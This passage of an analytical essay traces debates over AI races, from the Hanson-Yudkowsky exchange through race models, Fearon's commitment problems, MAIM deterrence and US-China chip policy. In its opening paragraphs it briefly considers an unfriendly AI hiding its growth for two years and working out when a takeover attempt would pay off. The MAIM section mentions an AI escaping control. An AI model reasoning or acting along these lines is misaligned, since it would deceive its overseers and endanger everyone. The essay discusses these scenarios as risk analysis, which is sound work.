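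Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of". His case therefore depends on secrecy as well as on the technology. A takeoff that finishes before anyone can respond is winner-take-all whatever people believe. But if it takes two years, other governments have time to find out, and their response will then depend partly on what they expect the leader to do.

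Hanson listed other doubts more briefly. He wondered whether one number for "smarts" could describe most of what different AIs can do, whether an AI's makers could slow its growth near human level to see what it wanted, and whether fast ems might manage a takeoff.

### Who would gamble everything?

No side in a race can be certain of winning, so whether it fights also depends on how it weighs a small chance of taking everything against a safe share. If a successful takeover were worth 1,000 to Yudkowsky's unfriendly AI, a safe share 10 and a failed attempt nothing, the AI would prefer to try whenever its chance of success was above 1%.

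Shulman had argued that creatures shaped by evolutionary competition would gamble in this way. If a hundred lineages of copies lived in the solar system, before any had sent out probes to colonize the stars, Shulman held that each would value a 1% chance of destroying the others and taking everything exactly as much as a peaceful 1% share. In *Evolved Desires*, posted on 5 December 2008, Hanson answered that selection favours logarithmic preferences. A creature with such preferences values every doubling of its resources equally, so going from 1% to 2% is worth as much to it as going from 50% to 100%.

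Suppose the losers of the war keep 0.01% of the resources. The natural logarithm of a guaranteed 1% share is about −4.6. Fighting gives a 1% chance of everything, which has a logarithm of 0, and a 99% chance of 0.01%, which has a logarithm of about −9.2. The average is about −9.1, so a creature with logarithmic preferences will refuse to fight unless its chance of winning is at least 50%. If the losers keep nothing, the logarithm of their share is minus infinity, and the creature will refuse unless it is certain to win.

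Hanson's reason was that growth multiplies: a lineage's final size is the product of its growth in many separate periods, so one disaster shrinks everything that follows. A commenter whom Hanson addressed as Wei gave the example of a cautious creature that leaves 100 offspring in each of 3,000 periods, and a risky one that leaves either 1 or 1,000 with equal chance. In any period, all the risky creatures have the same luck. The risky strategy has the higher average, at 500.5 offspring per period. But it ends up ahead only if it yields 1,000 in more than 2,000 of the periods, which practically never happens, so the cautious lineage almost always ends up far larger.

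Wei used the example to show that Hanson had overstated his mathematics. Hanson had claimed that nearly any preference over final outcomes, including a simple preference for more, turns into a logarithmic preference over each step. But a creature that wants the largest average final population should take the risky option every time, so the claim is false for that preference. Wei accepted that selection would still favour caution about risks that hit a whole lineage at once. When risks hit its members separately, the average is a good guide, and a lineage can reasonably gamble.

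Shulman also objected that the proof that gamblers die out relies on endless repetition, while the reachable universe, and so the number of gambles, is finite. He further argued that a creature with foresight, which cares directly about its lineage's final total, can be cautious while caution works best and then gamble when the situation changes. Selection wouldn't weed it out, because until then it acts just like a creature with logarithmic preferences. Yudkowsky made a similar point, that evolution can act only on visible differences in behaviour. He added that some choices don't multiply. A lineage might give a trustworthy partner 10% of its resources now in return for copies of itself in a billion years, and those who simply want more copies would make the most of such deals.

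Hanson ended with narrower claims. He said it isn't obvious that evolution produces creatures that care about final outcomes, or that such creatures would be risk-neutral. Even those that were would have to be rather confident that this was the last conflict before they staked everything on it. These claims are enough to answer anyone who treats a war over the solar system as inevitable. They are less reassuring about a fight to become a singleton, because the winner could make sure it was the last. Logarithmic preferences also wouldn't restrain an actor that is certain to win, since it would still prefer everything to 1%.

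## The same dispute in the analysis of AI races

Carl Shulman, who had argued with Hanson about which creatures would stake everything on a war, later co-wrote an early mathematical model of an AI race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies the danger, left out of "Total Tech Wars", that a team may win by cutting corners on safety and then cause a disaster with what it has built. The paper cites Yudkowsky but not Hanson. Its model includes a parameter for how much each team hates to lose, so it can be used to check part of Hanson's argument.

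### How much each team hates to lose

Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by choosing a lower safety level.

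In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity of 1 is close to the belief Hanson describes, that surrender is unacceptable, but Armstrong and colleagues take the enmity as given, while Hanson was asking where it comes from.

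Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level *s* a little, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because it replaces a rival's success with its own. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in *n* if there are *n* teams. The two balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

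| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The first two rows support Hanson, because the technology is the same in both and halving the enmity eliminates the danger if the teams are ignorant. But five teams who dislike losing only half as much still run a 60% risk, so a race can be very dangerous without anyone seeing it as a total war.

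Throughout the table, the risk is higher when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

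Hanson's remedies do less well in the model. He wanted information to leak, because leaks keep the leader from getting far ahead. But when every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means 90%, so a close race between teams with high enmity is about the worst case. At *e* = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is safe, so leaks help only if the teams don't much mind losing. Hanson's other idea, that rivals buy shares in each other, does better because it lowers the enmity. His kind of cross-holding, which gives the winner's owners 60 and the loser's 40, corresponds to an enmity of one third.

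*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that a rival's conduct matters. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but each participant who chose it built up a risk to themselves, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and that attitudes to risk alone could not explain them. This is roughly how people would be expected to behave in an assurance game. The experiment is weaker evidence about how governments would behave, and it put only the participant who chose unsafe development at risk, whereas an AI disaster would not harm only the careless side.

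### Talking a race into existence

Hanson's claim that belief can make a conflict real resembles a much older idea in sociology. According to the "Thomas theorem" of 1928, situations that people define as real are real in their consequences. Later writers on AI races could easily have reached the same idea without Hanson.

The work of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, comes closest to Hanson's warning about talk of winner-take-all technology. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate sources of risk. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and about conflict, and asked what researchers should do about it. The think tank CNAS (2019) went further, arguing that the danger for each country came from the perception of a race, which would make everyone rush unsafe systems into use, rather than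 from falling behind.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's later chapter on the United States and China, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh also warned that the story could become self-fulfilling.

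A journalist who worked with him sets out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about putting AI to use across industry. It never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would require. The article also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

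Hanson advised people not to treat others' talk of a total war as strong evidence for one, and talk of an AI race illustrates his point well. He attributed such talk to bias, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues add that some of the people who talk this way stand to gain from it, by winning contracts or avoiding regulation. That makes the problem harder, because someone selling a defence system has a reason not to change their mind, even when shown Chinese plans that might persuade someone who is merely biased.

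The evidence about China comes mostly from public documents and visible spending, and Rendall and colleagues say that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public". Several heads of Chinese AI companies do say they want to build AGI. The evidence on whether the story of a race has begun to fulfil itself is anecdotal. One example of how that could start comes from a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, where a Chinese participant pointed out that the US government's new AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

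### War without a mistake

Good evidence of peaceful intentions could prevent a war that would come only from mutual suspicion. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that such evidence isn't always enough. He argued that because war harms both sides, there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer. He found two main reasons why rational states might still fail to make it. One is that each side has reason to misrepresent what it privately knows about its own strength and resolve. The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal exists but one side can't be trusted to keep it later.

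Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 10. Each therefore expects 40 from fighting, and both would prefer an even split. But both know that next year one of them will have a new weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%. It will then expect 80 from fighting, so it will demand at least 80. That would leave the other state with 20 at most, whereas it can expect 40 if it attacks now. The rising state would promise to take only 55 next year, which would leave both better off than a war today, but once it has the weapon, nothing will force it to keep the promise. So the other state attacks now, even though neither has misjudged anything.

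Hanson's post doesn't separate this kind of war from the self-fulfilling kind, though the difference matters in practice. Two presidents who could read each other's minds could call off a war that rested on suspicion, but not this one, because the rising state's president may be sincere today and want something else next year, or may have left office by then. The same problem arises with Yudkowsky's cliff.

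Beliefs still matter, because an expected shift in power drives the attack. A government that wrongly expects a shift will make the same calculation and start a war, so Hanson's complaint about overrating first place applies here too. Fearon himself has doubts about whether AI would bring such a shift. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the more pessimistic view that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of attack before any state gets superintelligence.

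### Sabotage or restraint

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from this fear of a shift in power. They argue that if a rival were building an AI that could dominate a superpower, or that might escape control and kill everyone, the superpower would sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with spying and then tamper covertly with the AI's training. If that failed, it could openly attack the power and cooling of the data centres, and as a last resort bomb the centres themselves. Since every state knows this, they argue, none tries for a monopoly.

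Weeks before the paper appeared, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The paper is more cautious, and rejects a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence on the grounds that China would not wait to see how it turned out.

Hanson warns against sounding hostile, but Hendrycks and colleagues advise almost the opposite. They want each state's "readiness to maim" to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack or thinks they can get away with a dash for power. Which advice is better depends on what would cause the war. A credible threat of sabotage helps if the cause is a commitment problem, because it takes away the rising state's chance of ever getting the weapon. But if the cause is suspicion, announcing that you have prepared attacks on the other side's laboratories makes war more likely.

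The threat also has to work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless. Many officials would also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

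*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China has a strong reason to attack an American project before it finishes. A technology that advances so quickly would also be especially hard to control, and whoever did control it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China.

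Secrecy doesn't help. If China can steal the research, the United States gains little from the race, and if China can't, it has more reason to strike. Leaks therefore give the side that is behind an alternative to war, an effect Hanson didn't mention.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", which is another name for an assurance game. They take the idea from Robert Jervis's work of 1978, thirty years before Hanson's post. In their illustrative numbers, two states that hold back get 10 each and two that race get 1 each. Their description of the game implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and its rival 0, though their printed table, read in the usual order, has these the other way round. If the description is right, holding back is the better choice when the probability that the rival will also hold back is above one in nine. That threshold is low, but it would rise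 to one in two if a state racing alone got 9. If that state got more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always better.

Advocates of racing tend to think the AI race is already a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that these advocates overestimate the prize for winning and overlook that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

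Another example from *The Manhattan Trap* illustrates the weaker version of Hanson's claim with numbers. In the example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If its estimate for China had been 5%, it would have held back. China may be making the same calculation about the United States.

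Katzke and Futerman propose inspection as the way out. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. This is probably the weakest part of their case. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that some of the most powerful corporations are already paying for such projects, and those corporations also sell ordinary AI. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make inspection even harder.

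### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the obvious historical test, and it gives both Hanson and Yudkowsky some trouble.

The United States built the bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, but it was mistaken. In 1942 the German army gave up on producing a bomb in time for the war, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly everyone else kept working on it.

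The Americans' false belief that they were racing Germany for the bomb helped produce an enormous weapons project, which outlived the belief. This is good evidence for Hanson's argument, but it also counts against his strongest claim, that a total war exists whenever one substantial group believes in it. Although the two countries were at war, they were not racing for the bomb, however firmly the Americans believed they were.

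From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with the bomb, and everyone expected the Soviet Union to get one eventually. By Fearon's logic, this should have been a dangerous time. The United States did not attack, though Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. They also recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States did not attack China either.

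A commitment problem leads to war only if the expected shift in power is large and near enough to outweigh the losses from fighting, and in the 1940s it probably wasn't. The United States had about fifty bombs in mid-1948, the Soviet army was in central Europe, and American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came. Moral reluctance may also have mattered. We can't tell from this case how much each factor mattered, but it shows that a four-year lead in the most destructive weapon of its time needn't end in conquest.

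Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the bomb wasn't winner-take-all in his sense. Owning one bomb didn't help much in designing a better one, so the American lead didn't compound, and spies inside the Manhattan Project passed its secrets to Moscow. The four quiet years are therefore much better evidence about a technology that gives its owner a large but temporary advantage than about one that could use its advantage to make itself stronger every week.

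Before the first test, physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, that puts his enmity towards Nazi Germany below 1. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses enmity above 1, a level that Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

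### Chips, copying and lead time

American policy on selling computer chips to China changed when the government changed its mind about AI, though the rival was the same. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. According to Transformer, Biden officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would permanently dominate the rest. Several officials in the Trump administration doubted that AGI was near. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that the United States would win by having the world run on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The administration later allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China.

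Both administrations talked about a race with China, but they disagreed about whether one side could win it decisively. That disagreement was enough to turn a policy of denying China chips into one of selling them. The comparison is complicated by Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips and had supporters in the White House. Still, it suggests that the danger comes more from believing one side can win decisively than from the general idea of competing with China.

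The idea of a race also makes it harder to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain lasting military superiority, but by September 2026 he was among those calling for a slowdown. President Trump played down those calls. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there.

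Hanson's expectation that know-how leaks has held up fairly well so far in AI. An article in Lawfare argues against the metaphor of a race on the grounds that there is no finish line and that rivals rapidly copy and distil what the leader knows. Distilling a model means training another one on its answers, which is much cheaper than starting from nothing.

The argument that one side could gain a decisive lead now rests on what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead might then grow quickly, as each improvement speeds up the next. This is Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about a technology that makes its own supplies, applied to research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that even a modest version of this feedback could fit ten years of progress into one.

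Leaks would still help the followers in that world, but less than they do today. Suppose a rival copies everything the leader does three months later. If progress ran ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, the rival would be behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The delay might also grow, because distilling a model requires access to its answers, and a company or government that thinks it is in a winner-take-all race may keep its best model to itself.
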